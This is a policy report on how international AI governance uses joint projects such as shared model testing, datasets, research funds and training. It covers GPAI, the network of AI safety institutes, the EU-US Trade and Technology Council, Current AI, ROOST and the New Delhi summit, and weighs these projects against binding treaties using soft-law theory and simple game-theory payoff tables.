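# Joint projects as a tool of international AI governance: how they are chosen, how they are evaluated and what they achieve

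## What is project-based cooperation on AI?

In project-based cooperation on AI, public bodies from several countries choose a defined task, such as testing a model or building a dataset, and carry it out together without their governments first agreeing on binding rules. In October and November 2024, for example, the AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore (government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks) each gave Meta's model Llama 3.1 405B the same set of school maths problems. The scores they recorded differed by more than five percentage points. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), the three teams then swapped code and output logs and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and in how long an answer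 they allowed.

No treaty required the institutes to run this test, and they owed each other nothing afterwards. They hoped to develop a habit of testing in the same way. The group behind the exercise described its aim as building common best practices. It has since renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and this report calls it "the Network" under both names.

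### What counts as a joint project

A joint project is a limited piece of work that organisations from several countries carry out to make a stated product, and anyone can check whether that product exists. The organisations may be ministries, institutes, universities or companies. They may sign contracts to staff or pay for the work, but they take on no legal duties beyond the project.

The clearest official statement of the approach comes from the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative founded in 2020 to run applied AI projects. In its *Terms of Reference* (2022), the member governments gave GPAI the task of facilitating "international project-oriented collaboration". Membership and participation "do not entail any legally binding rights or obligations", and a member can leave by sending a letter. Expert groups propose projects and governments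 approve them. GPAI was to concentrate on putting principles into practice "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy". An annex copies those principles word for word from a recommendation of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies.

The separation was never complete. Ministers could expel a member by a two-thirds vote if they judged that it had failed its commitments, and they could issue public recommendations based on the experts' work. Neither power created a legal duty, but both went beyond carrying out projects such as building a dataset.

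Joint projects are easy to confuse with several other instruments. One is the treaty, which creates legally binding rules, as the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence does. It opened for signature in September 2024. EMEP, the programme that measures how air pollution crosses borders in Europe, is a borderline case because it is a joint project that governments must fund under a treaty. Its scientists began their joint measurements in the 1970s, before any treaty on the subject existed, and governments signed the protocol that obliges them to pay for the work in 1984.

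A declaration of principles records what its signatories think should happen. In September 2026 leaders and ministers of some twenty countries, together with the president of the European Commission, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the office of Finland's president published. They asked for mandatory testing before release and for UN members to explore creating an international institution, but none of them undertook to build anything. On 9 November nine states and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. Building the repository would be a joint project, but the signatories named no builder, budget or deadline, so for now the promise counts as a declaration.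 The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Joint projects have no enforcement power either, but they produce something that outsiders can inspect.

Technical standards are even closer to joint projects, because a joint project can produce a text that closely resembles a standard. A standard usually means a specification that a recognised standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, adopts through a formal procedure. Regulators or buyers can then demand that others meet it. In July 2026 the Network completed its *Best Practice* (2026), a guide to the automated evaluation of large language models. It covers the choice of benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), the settings and scoring criteria that make two evaluations comparable, and the logs that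 evaluators should keep, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) by UK AISI (now the AI Security Institute). The guide offers recommendations that third-party evaluators are free to ignore. It was written as a joint project and would become a standard only if a standards body adopted it.

A permanent joint laboratory has its own staff and budget and no end date. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has worked this way since 1954. GPAI's Expert Support Centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo also outlast any single project and help international experts run one project after another, but each centre is a national institute with national funding. A standing agreement to work together is not enough to create a joint laboratory either. The UK and US AI safety institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, but each kept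 its own staff and premises.

### The main bodies, 2018 to 2026

GPAI and the OECD merged their AI work in July 2024 and kept the GPAI name. The OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* gives its membership as 46 countries plus the European Union, with a community of over 500 experts. The merged partnership has also moved somewhat away from the 2022 formula. Its members now meet twice a year in a plenary that discusses AI governance and endorses policy outputs as well as approving the work programme.

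The Network is smaller and more technical. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it dropped "safety institutes" from its title. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to evolving priorities and announced that Britain would act as coordinator. Members can evidently work on the same test for rather different reasons. The American member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) is blunter than the British announcement, saying that CAISI takes part to further practices that "promote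 innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

The AI summits bring together government and company leaders. They give the bodies that run projects a deadline and a place to meet, but do not run projects themselves. The Atlantic Council judges that a statement from the 2024 Seoul summit helped lay the groundwork for the institutes to share expertise, datasets and infrastructure. The next summit is due in Geneva in June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026). Geneva also hosted the first Global Dialogue on AI governance, a United Nations forum, in July 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026).

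| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2018 | Canada and France announce plans for an international panel on AI, the forerunner of GPAI |
| May 2019 | OECD governments adopt the AI Principles |
| June 2020 | Fifteen founding members launch GPAI |
| November 2022 | GPAI's council approves revised terms of reference in Tokyo |
| November 2023 | The UK hosts the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park |
| May 2024 | Seoul summit; governments declare that they intend to link their institutes |
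| July 2024 | GPAI and the OECD merge their AI work |
| November 2024 | The Network meets for the first time, in San Francisco |
| February 2025 | Paris summit |
| December 2025 | The Network changes its name |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit; the Network publishes points of consensus on testing |
| July 2026 | The Network completes its first best-practice guide; the Global Dialogue meets in Geneva |
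| September 2026 | Leaders issue the call for mandatory testing |
| November 2026 | Nine states and nine companies sign the Paris Declaration |

The countries that join the projects are not always the ones that sign the declarations. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were missing from the September call when it appeared. The United Kingdom, France and Japan later signed the Paris text. The United States did not, yet it belongs to both GPAI and the Network, and India belongs to GPAI. China belongs to neither, so joint projects run through these two bodies proceed without one of the two leading AI powers.

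### What the projects produce

AI projects fall into four types according to their product.

A joint test produces results and, often more usefully, an explanation of them. The Network followed its maths exercise with a *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) and with tests of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Two institutes can also run joint tests on their own. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3's cyber capabilities, which the British and American institutes published in July 2026.

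Datasets and tools are products that other people can reuse. GPAI's terms list both, along with reviews of existing research, which can also be reused. Some shared tools are built outside joint projects. The British institute built the testing software Inspect and released it publicly in April 2024, months before the Network existed. The institutes then used it alongside another platform, Moonshot, in their first joint test.

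In a pooled research fund, several backers pay into one programme, and the product is the research it supports. The Alignment Project, which UK AISI leads and Canada's institute helps back, funds alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. By February 2026 it had raised £27 million and chosen 60 projects to fund. GPAI's terms also allowed members to pay into a shared seed fund.

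A training programme produces people who can do the work. Courses are the obvious form, but staff exchanges also build skills, and the British-American agreement of April 2024 provides for transfers of experts. This type of project matters most to governments with few specialists. The leaders who signed the September call asked that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation, and a finished test report alone does not provide that access.

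### Separating a product from its effect

Evaluators of public programmes distinguish between outputs, outcomes and impacts, which press releases often conflate. An output is what a project produces, an outcome is what its users then do differently, and an impact is what changes in the world as a result. In the maths exercise, the output was a set of scores and a list of lessons about method. If the Singapore institute now sets its answer-length limits before each test, that is an outcome. An impact might be a developer catching a dangerous fault that it would otherwise have released. Organisations readily report outputs partly because they are easy to count.

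To credit any of this to a project, an evaluator also needs to estimate what would have happened without it. That is difficult here because the British and American institutes had already agreed to test models together, and Inspect was free to download, so some convergence was likely anyway. The Network's points of consensus raise the same difficulty. NIST wrote that the consensus reflected many of CAISI's ongoing efforts, including draft guidance that CAISI had already released for comment. If an American evaluator follows the agreed method, the most likely explanation may be that the method was American to begin with. Stronger evidence would come from a member that had worked differently before adopting the method.

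### Four degrees of shared safety practice

A shared safety practice is a method for testing AI or reducing its risks that bodies in several countries use in their own work, outside the joint project. Cooperation can stop well short of that, or go past it, so it helps to separate four degrees:

1. Institutes agree on a method in words.
2. They use it in a joint exercise.
3. They use it in their own work.
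4. Developers change what they do.

Agreement in words can be far from agreement in practice, as the reporting of uncertainty shows. A model's score on a benchmark is an estimate, and a margin of error shows how much a reader can rely on a small difference between scores. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, reports that the Network's members agreed that uncertainty estimates are critical for statistical validity. It is easy to agree to such a statement. Other points on the same list, such as that evaluations need clear objectives, are so general that an institute could accept them without changing anything it does. The participants did not reach consensus on a more practical matter, how flexible a template for test reports should be.

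The second degree, use in a joint exercise, is harder to reach. In the 2024 maths test, the American and British teams published their scores with a margin of error, while Singapore's score appeared without one. The three institutes were in weekly contact but had not agreed on a common way to report a single number. A joint exercise that required margins from everyone would reach the second degree, but it would reveal little about habits, since people often follow an exercise's rules only during the exercise.

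Only the third degree meets the definition of a shared safety practice. The evidence for it comes from the reports that institutes write when they test alone. It depends on whether those reports include margins of error, whether they did so before the joint work began, and whether institutes outside the Network adopted margins of error at the same pace.

Developers are a further step away, because they, not the institutes, build and release the models. They sometimes receive the results in time to act on them. NIST reported that the US and UK institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gave the company their findings before the model's release in October 2024. Anthropic therefore had an opportunity to change the model or its safeguards. Showing that the fourth degree was reached would require knowing what, if anything, Anthropic changed because of the findings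 and would not have changed anyway.

The degrees also don't have to occur in order. A developer might fix a fault after a test by two institutes that had never agreed on a general method, and an institute might adopt Inspect without joining an exercise.

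## Why would governments choose joint projects over binding rules?

Governments that choose a joint project give up the ability to hold their partners to anything once the work ends. Functionalists accept that loss because they expect cooperation on easy tasks to spread to hard ones. Legal scholars point out that a modest agreement is often the only one governments can reach. Experimentalists want arrangements that governments can correct as they learn.

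### The case for working together first

Functionalism dates from the 1940s, when reformers were arguing over what a world organisation should look like. Functionalists thought governments that would never agree on a constitution could still work together on a practical problem, such as controlling a disease. They expected the officials involved to get into the habit of cooperating and learn whom they could rely on. In time, they thought, governments would be able to cooperate on matters that had been too sensitive before.

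The first premise holds up well for AI, since the British and American institutes run the same tests despite their different aims. But the argument depends mostly on the last premise. School maths problems are harmless, so testing models on them together matters for safety mainly if it leads to something more demanding.

Hard law, in its full form, combines a binding obligation, precise wording and an outside body with authority to interpret the text. Soft law weakens one or more of these. Softer terms are easier to negotiate, intrude less on sovereignty and help governments with different interests compromise. They also suit problems that nobody understands well yet. A government that signs a precise rule on AI testing may commit itself to a method that looks mistaken in two years, whereas a joint project lets it find out fairly cheaply which methods work.

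*International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) points out that the popularity of soft law is puzzling, because states routinely leave important final deals unenforceable and large companies rarely do. Part of its explanation is that punishment between states is wasteful. When a company breaks a contract and pays damages, its partner gains what it loses, but when a state breaks a treaty, its reputation suffers and its partner gains nothing. A treaty deters more violations than a softer agreement does, but each violation that still happens leaves the parties with a larger combined loss, so they sometimes do better with the softer form. Soft law also makes it easier for a state to abandon an outdated rule and push the others to update it.

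Non-binding agreements are also easier to conclude, because specialists can often do so themselves, without the clearance that a treaty needs. Guzman and Meyer give the example of competition regulators, who sign memoranda on sharing information without formal government approval. An AI safety institute can take part in a joint test in much the same way.

Lower risk is a common but weaker explanation for why cautious governments would prefer soft law, since a government that can walk away easily has partners who can do the same, as Guzman and Meyer note. The case for soft law also applies only partly to joint projects. Guzman and Meyer count non-binding promises as soft law only if they create expectations about future conduct. Many projects promise only the product itself, so they are as flexible as soft law but do not create those expectations.

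Experimentalist governance turns learning into a procedure. Sabel and Zeitlin (2011), in *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance*, define it by four elements:

- Central and local bodies, together with outside stakeholders, set provisional goals and measures of progress.
- Local bodies have broad freedom to pursue the goals in their own way.
- In return, they must report regularly and let their peers compare their results with those of bodies that tried something else.
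- Everyone periodically revises the goals, measures and procedures in light of the comparison.

Joint projects suit problems whose solution nobody knows in advance, when no single power can impose its own answer. In *Experimentalist governance*, Sabel and Zeitlin write that people must discover the goals and methods for such problems while solving them. AI testing fits this description well, as the institutes' 2024 maths exercise showed.

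But the institutes had no obligation to keep reporting to their peers on the tests they ran alone. This omission matters because *Global Experimentalist Governance* (De Burca, Keohane and Sabel, 2014) divides experimentalist governance into five steps and requires all of them. The paper adds that these arrangements often depend on a "penalty default", an outcome that every party dislikes and that follows if they fail to cooperate.

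Forestry is an example of how outside pressure can work. After governments failed to agree on a forest convention, private groups created the Forest Stewardship Council in the early 1990s to certify sustainable timber, and a rival umbrella body for industry schemes followed. Retailers, government purchasers and industry associations then compared the schemes publicly. According to Sabel and Zeitlin, this pushed the industry schemes to raise their standards and the Council to make certification cheaper. It probably helped that some of those comparing the schemes were customers. AI safety institutes don't compete for customers in this way, so they have less to lose if they compare badly with their peers.

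Sabel and Zeitlin also concede that experimentalist arrangements are hard to start between states. States with sharply different views may not agree even on broad goals, and one powerful state may be able to block the others. The Network avoids some of this difficulty because it has only ten members and China is not one of them.

### The shallow-cooperation objection

High compliance with treaties can be misleading, because states choose which agreements to make and seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect to break. They may comply because the agreements they chose require little of them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) make this argument in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, responding to scholars they call the managerial school. Those scholars had found that states mostly keep their treaties without any threat of punishment, and concluded that enforcement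 matters little. Downs and colleagues accept the finding but reject the conclusion.

They therefore ask how deep an agreement is, meaning how far it requires states to change what they would otherwise have done. Evaluating a joint project involves the same counterfactual comparison.

Deeper agreements need heavier punishments for cheating, as a tariff model illustrates. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them by the same amount. As the cut gets larger, both sides gain more from the deal, but the temptation to cheat grows faster. A 5 percent cut survives if each country answers cheating with two periods of high tariffs. Even a threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, including how much the countries value the future.

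The historical evidence is mixed. The SALT II arms treaty of 1979 would have let the superpowers' stock of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent, roughly what both were planning anyway. In trade, governments used sanctions only once under the old GATT system. When they agreed to much deeper liberalisation in the 1990s, they also made retaliation nearly automatic under the new World Trade Organization. Both cases support the theory. But the treaties that ended the Cold War arms race in Europe required deep cuts without providing for enforcement. Downs and colleagues acknowledge such agreements but argue that the Soviet collapse makes it hard to know what would have happened without them. That is a fair point, but it also makes their theory harder to refute.

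If they are right, the fact that AI projects run smoothly shows very little. To take part in a joint test, an institute has to commit some staff time and be willing to discuss its methods. Its government doesn't have to give up a military or commercial advantage, so finishing the test cannot show that the government would give one up.

One reply from defenders of joint projects is that a shallow agreement can still be valuable. Downs and colleagues see nothing wrong with modest cooperation in itself and allow that its benefits may be large. For example, agreeing on how long a model's answers may be requires almost nothing of an institute, and it removes a source of error from every later comparison.

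Shallow agreements can also deepen. Downs and colleagues call the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, shallow because most of the cuts in emissions came before ratification, and they cite research suggesting that it recorded reductions polluters were already prepared to make. De Burca and colleagues look at the process the treaty started, in which members had to reassess their controls every four years and expert committees worked out, industry by industry, whether substitutes for the harmful chemicals were feasible. These accounts are compatible, because a treaty can begin with easy commitments and include a good procedure for finding harder ones.

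The ozone case counts against replacing rules with projects, though. Its expert committees worked under a binding protocol that restricted trade with countries outside it, and De Burca and colleagues consider the threat of sanctions indispensable in the protocol's early years.

Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, the best-known members of the managerial school, attribute most treaty violations to vague texts, weak administrations and changed circumstances. If that's right, joint projects could prevent many violations by supplying training and shared methods. Downs and colleagues counter with the naval treaty that the great powers concluded in Washington in the 1920s. Japan's cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 percent, and two American aircraft carriers were nearly 3,000 tons over the limit. A lack of administrative capacity doesn't explain these violations. American officials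 knew of or suspected some of Japan's, but domestic politics kept them from responding. The same could happen with AI, since a joint test that finds a dangerous capability protects people only if somebody acts on the result.

Downs and colleagues also acknowledge that their objection assumes states often gain by cheating on agreements that they would all like to see kept. If such cases are rare, the objection largely fails.

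### Two games with numbers

Game theory helps separate problems where a country gains by cheating from those where it doesn't. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is country A's payoff and the second is country B's. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

Suppose the two countries' institutes must each choose a method for testing models. Each prefers the method its own software already supports, but both care more about getting comparable results.

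| | B uses method X | B uses method Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses method X** | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **A uses method Y** | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

This is a coordination game. If the institutes agree on method X, B would have slightly preferred Y, but switching to Y alone would cut its payoff from 3 to 1, so the agreement holds without threats. Guzman and Meyer compare such cases to the choice of an Olympic host, where cities compete hard for the games but the losers don't stage rival ones. A closer parallel to AI testing is their example of a non-binding agreement among 27 maritime authorities, which harmonises how they inspect ships for safety and pollution.

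Now suppose that each country has a powerful but risky AI system and must decide whether to hold it back.

| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A releases** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B holds back, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by holding back. If B releases, A gets 1 by releasing and 0 by holding back. Releasing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both release and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

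Adding a joint project does little to change the incentive to release. Suppose the two countries also run a testing programme that is worth half a point to each of them, whatever they decide about release. Every number in the table rises by 0.5, so A still gains one point by releasing. Even if B would expel A from the programme for releasing, A would get 4 by releasing alone and 3.5 by holding back.

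A penalty of two points for releasing would solve the problem, because A would then do better to hold back whatever B did. If B held back, A would get 3 by holding back too and 2 by releasing. If B released, A would get 0 by holding back and minus 1 by releasing. But a treaty can be binding without carrying a penalty that large. If a country that breaks it loses only half a point in reputation, releasing alone is still worth 3.5. Treaties need enforcement strong enough to outweigh the gain from releasing, and Downs and colleagues say that states are reluctant to provide it.

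When countries face the same choice repeatedly, the threat of retaliation can substitute for a formal penalty. A country that releases first gains one point now. If the other then releases in every later round, the first country loses two points each time, because it gets 1 instead of 3. With these numbers, restraint can last as long as each country values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. Each side must also be able to notice what the other has done, which joint testing might make easier. Later rounds must matter too. If the country that moves first gains a permanent lead, the threat of future retaliation does little to deter it.

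Joint projects therefore work well for choosing a common method, finding out why results differ and training people to do the work, but poorly for restraining a government or company that expects to gain by moving ahead. Some shared tasks may also turn into problems of restraint. Once a test score affects whether a company can sell its model, an institute may be tempted to choose settings that raise the scores of companies in its own country, and self-interest no longer keeps it to the agreed method. Guzman and Meyer note that states unsure which kind of problem they face may prefer a treaty for this reason.

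### Does trust carry over?

Trust, in the sense of confidence that the other side will hold back, doesn't solve a one-off prisoner's dilemma. If A is certain that B will hold back, A can release and collect 4 points, with less risk than if it were unsure about B. This would be a problem for a functionalist who accepted both tables but argued that success in the coordination game builds the trust countries need for the prisoner's dilemma.

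Trust does help in a slightly different situation. Suppose joint research shows that a country gains much less from being first than it had thought, so that releasing alone is worth 2 instead of 4 and the other numbers stay the same. A now prefers to hold back if B does, by 3 to 2, and prefers to release only if it expects B to release. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both countries want restraint but each fears being alone in it, so the trust built over years of working together could lead them both to hold back. The research finding has to come first, though, because good relations between testers would not have changed the payoffs by themselves.

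There are further reasons to doubt that trust built in joint projects carries over to other areas. In Guzman and Meyer's account, a state builds a valuable reputation by keeping its promises even when that requires sacrifice. Finishing a project that demands little gives it few chances to do so. Scholars also disagree about whether a state has one reputation or a separate one for each subject, and about whether that reputation belongs to the state or to the government of the day. If reputations are separate, an excellent record in joint testing is weak evidence of restraint in an AI race. The engineers who exchange code with foreign colleagues also do not decide whether to release a model.

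A narrower version of the functionalist claim still holds. Working together can make restraint more likely when both sides already want it and mainly lack reassurance, or when the work itself reduces what they would gain by cheating. Whether past projects have led to binding rules is a historical question.

### Treaty or projects: the current argument

Supporters of an AI safety treaty see the prisoner's dilemma as the central problem. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 and reports that their advocates fear competition will lead states to neglect safety. Harm from AI also crosses borders, and checking compliance would require international cooperation because the supply chain for AI hardware is global. The paper proposes a treaty that sets a threshold for the computing power used in training. Developers who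 exceed it would face mandatory audits of their models, security and management. A network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

That would give bodies like those in the Network a power that none of their joint projects gives them. Scholefield and colleagues also review a proposal by Robert Trager and others to enforce standards through trade. An international organisation would certify countries that meet its standards, and certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. A large enough loss of trade could serve as the penalty missing from the table above.

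Treaty advocates face two problems that joint projects might ease. They disagree about where to set the compute threshold, with proposals ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousand-fold difference. The audits would also rely on tests that are still immature. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's view that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A treaty that lets inspectors halt a training run needs tests that a government will accept even when the result is unwelcome, and joint projects are one way to develop them. Some researchers favour a framework convention, in which governments agree on broad obligations first and fill in the details later, partly because it leaves time for this work.

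Sceptics think treaties will not be feasible for some time. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, whose work Scholefield and colleagues also review, cite geopolitical rivalry, the different approaches of the United States, China and the European Union, and slow ratification. They propose building on existing initiatives and letting countries choose which ones to join.

Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025), in *Pragmatic pluralism*, make a more optimistic case for practical cooperation. They examined 327 documents issued between 2015 and 2024 by the African Union, the G20 and the Asian and Pacific forums ASEAN and APEC. All four bodies prioritised the same ten themes but chose different instruments. To reduce bias in AI systems, for example, APEC chose supervised trials of new rules and the African Union chose more representative data. Turobov and colleagues call this functional equivalence and argue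 that governments can work together on problems such as climate adaptation and education without adopting one model of regulation.

The evidence supports the claim that governments with different systems recognise many of the same problems. It is weaker on whether their different instruments achieve the same results, because official documents record intentions and agreement is easy to find on themes as broad as "digital transformation". Countries also rarely gain by letting their partners down on climate adaptation or education, so success in those areas would be welcome but would not resolve the dilemma over risky AI systems.

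Both sides can cite events in 2026. The September call for mandatory testing showed that some twenty governments wanted more than voluntary projects, but the United States and China, the two countries whose restraint would matter most, did not join it. Advocates of practical cooperation can reasonably say that joint testing, in which the United States does take part, is the cooperation currently available. Downs and colleagues would reply that it is available because it requires so little of governments.

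## Which international AI initiatives work through joint projects?

Outside GPAI and the Network, most joint AI projects aim to widen access to AI, support development or advance research, and few concern safety. These projects are still useful to study because some are old enough to show whether donors paid, engineers built something and governments stayed interested after the launch. Launch announcements rarely make clear how much of the promised money has been spent or whether people use the tools that exist.

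### EU-US research for the public good

The European Union and the United States set up the Trade and Technology Council (TTC) in 2021 to coordinate their policies on trade and technology and, less openly, to align their approaches to China. A research programme followed in January 2023, when officials from the US State Department and the European Commission signed an administrative arrangement, an agreement between departments that needs no treaty. It covered extreme weather and climate forecasting, emergency management, medicine, electricity grids and farming. Sullivan (2023) promised "a joint development model and integrated research" in *Statement by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*. According to the European Commission's *The European Union and the United States of America strengthen cooperation* (2023), the partners also meant to share their results with like-minded countries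 that lacked the means to do the work themselves.

Fifteen months later the two governments were still reporting on plans. The White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024), issued after a ministerial meeting in Leuven, praised their working groups for "defining critical milestones for deliverables" on weather, energy, emergency response and reconstruction. This meant the groups had agreed what to make and by when. Health and farming were further behind. Nextgov's *US, EU update shared AI taxonomy, unveil new research alliance* (2024) reported that the governments also announced a research alliance called AI for Public Good.

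Outside the research programme, the TTC's work on AI was more closely related to safety. It produced at least one finished item, a list of AI terms with definitions that the EU and the US both accept, and in Leuven the EU's AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute agreed to begin a dialogue on benchmarks and risks.

The ministers have not met since. The Polish Institute of International Affairs noted in *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump* that at least one more meeting should have taken place in late 2024 or early 2025, and thought the new Trump administration would probably ignore the council rather than abolish it. By May 2025, the Institut Montaigne's *Lessons from the TTC for Europe's Foreign Economic Policy* had called the council "effectively defunct", although nobody had formally ended it.

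The European side of the research continued anyway. A call for tenders titled *AI for Public Good Lot 1*, which closed in March 2026, invited bids to develop AI for breast and prostate cancer imaging and for managing electricity grids. Its stated purpose was to cover the EU's share of the EU-US collaboration. The European Commission's *AI public good submit your tender new societal impact projects* invites bids for, among other things, a "digital twin" for towns hit by disasters, a computer model that local authorities could use to assess damage, estimate the cost of rebuilding and track progress. The weather research is based at ECMWF, the European weather forecasting centre.

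Three years after the signing, the EU was still looking for contractors in some of the original fields. The tools these contractors build may well be useful, but they will be joint products only if American agencies contribute data, staff or test sites.

The wider quarrel between Brussels and Washington may explain why nobody revived the council, but it explains less well why the meetings stopped. *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust* (Scott, 2026) reports that the White House's failed attempt to annex Greenland in early 2026 was a turning point for European officials, and that hostile rhetoric now hampers work even on nominally apolitical digital topics. But the council had gone quiet well before then, and the period in which it was due to hold the meeting it missed fell partly in the last months of the Biden administration.

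Either way, the case is hard for functionalists to explain. Officials from both sides had worked in joint groups on weather forecasting, one of the least controversial subjects, but this did not keep the council going. Scott also observes that the two sides are gradually moving closer on AI governance and children's online safety despite the loss of trust, which suggests that policies can converge without much cooperation.

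Some analysts think the research could restart on a narrower basis. The German Marshall Fund's *Where Transatlantic AI Cooperation Can Still Work* recommends techniques such as federated learning for partners who do not trust each other with sensitive data. In a federated project between hospitals, for example, each hospital trains a copy of a model on its own patients' records and shares only the changes to the model, which the partners then combine. The partners need less trust in each other because the records never leave the hospital, but they still have to guard against model changes that reveal something about the patients.

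### Two projects from the Paris summit

The Paris summit of February 2025 launched two organisations that build or pay for shared AI tools. Current AI is a non-profit that wants to create a free public alternative to commercial AI. ROOST, short for Robust Open Online Safety Tools, gives online platforms free software for finding and removing abuse.

Current AI's launch announcement, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), described it as "a $400 million investment" from the French government, other governments, foundations and companies. Fortune's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025) called the sum an initial endowment and gave a target of $2.5 billion over five years. The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind* reported that by July 2026 backers had committed a little over $400 million,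 including €100 million from France, and that Current AI had just awarded its first grants, worth $3.2 million in total. The earlier terms "investment" and "endowment" suggest money already received, not just committed.

That is less than 1 percent of the commitments, about sixteen months after the launch. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Current AI also spends money on staff and its own products, and a new funder needs time to choose well. Its chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, rejects size as the measure of success. The $2.5 billion is still a fundraising goal, and reports that mention it alongside the organisation can easily give the impression that somebody has promised the money.

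The grants went to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. They support datasets for more than 50 African languages, offline tools that keep Indigenous communities' data in their own territory, and tools for auditing AI systems. Current AI has also worked with the Indian government's language unit on Suno Sutra, a pocket-sized device that runs AI offline in 22 Indian languages. Other developers can reuse the design.

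Current AI's chatbot, Alpha Chat, fits the definition of a joint project almost exactly. Ten organisations, among them Hugging Face, Mozilla and the MIT Media Lab, built it in seven weeks, and each supplied one part, such as a model, safety software or computing power. The model is Apertus, which Switzerland developed as a national alternative to commercial systems. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot* calls Alpha Chat an experimental prototype and the first milestone in a twelve-month effort. The prototype shows that the parts work together, but not yet that people will choose it over the free chatbots that large companies offer.

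ROOST had far less money but has made more progress with its users. Bloomberg's *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (2025) reported that Alphabet, OpenAI, Roblox, Discord and others had raised more than $27 million for it. François's *Launching ROOST* put the initial funding at $28 million. These figures are also for money raised, not money spent.

ROOST moved quickly partly because it started with existing software. Its two main tools are Osprey and Coop. Osprey applies a platform's rules to activity as it happens and could, for instance, flag a new account that messages dozens of children within an hour. Coop gives human moderators a place to review what the software has flagged. According to ROOST's project roadmap, Discord built and donated Osprey, and ROOST acquired Coop's technology from the company Cove. ROOST then made both tools free to use and adapt.

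ROOST's *Safety for Everyone* lists Bluesky, Discord and Matrix as users of Osprey. Discord's use should not count as evidence of ROOST's effect, because Discord wrote the software. Bluesky and Matrix are better evidence, although they might have bought or built something similar without ROOST. Coop reached version 1.0 in June 2026, and ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* describes one small team that uses it. In its review of 2025, ROOST named adoption as a priority for 2026, which is sensible because people can download its products without using them.

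Of the initiatives in this survey, ROOST has come closest to a shared safety practice, because several organisations use the same tool, Osprey, in their daily work. But these organisations are platforms dealing with abuse by their users, and Osprey would not help a government institute find out whether an advanced model can assist a cyberattack. Governments also played a small part in ROOST, providing the summit at which companies and charities announced it.

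### The India summit's projects

The New Delhi summit of February 2026 ended with a declaration that 89 countries and the EU endorsed, according to the Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026). Far fewer countries backed the summit's specific outputs. In *India AI Summit*, the Indian think tank CPPR reports that 22 countries backed a charter on spreading access to AI, 20 countries and UNICEF backed an alliance on inclusion, and 24 countries backed principles for retraining workers. CPPR sees this as a strength because nearly 100 countries could take part without having to agree on one binding text.

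The charter and the retraining principles are declarations. The summit also produced a modest product with the International Labour Organization, the Equitable AI Transitions Playbook, which is a guide to managing AI's effects on jobs. Its effect depends on whether labour ministries use it.

Two outputs of the India AI Impact Summit call for governments to build something together. The Global AI Impact Commons is a platform for copying AI applications that have worked elsewhere. A health ministry, for example, could use it to find and adapt another country's screening tool. The Trusted AI Commons is the summit's main project on safety. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) describes it as a repository of tools and benchmarks. CPPR considers its framework the most substantive result of the working group on safe and trusted AI.

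In the official text from India's Ministry of External Affairs, the governments "take note of" the Impact Commons as a voluntary initiative. Diplomats use "take note of" to acknowledge something without committing to it. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* reports that the text refers to the development of the Trusted AI Commons, so the repository was still to be built in February.

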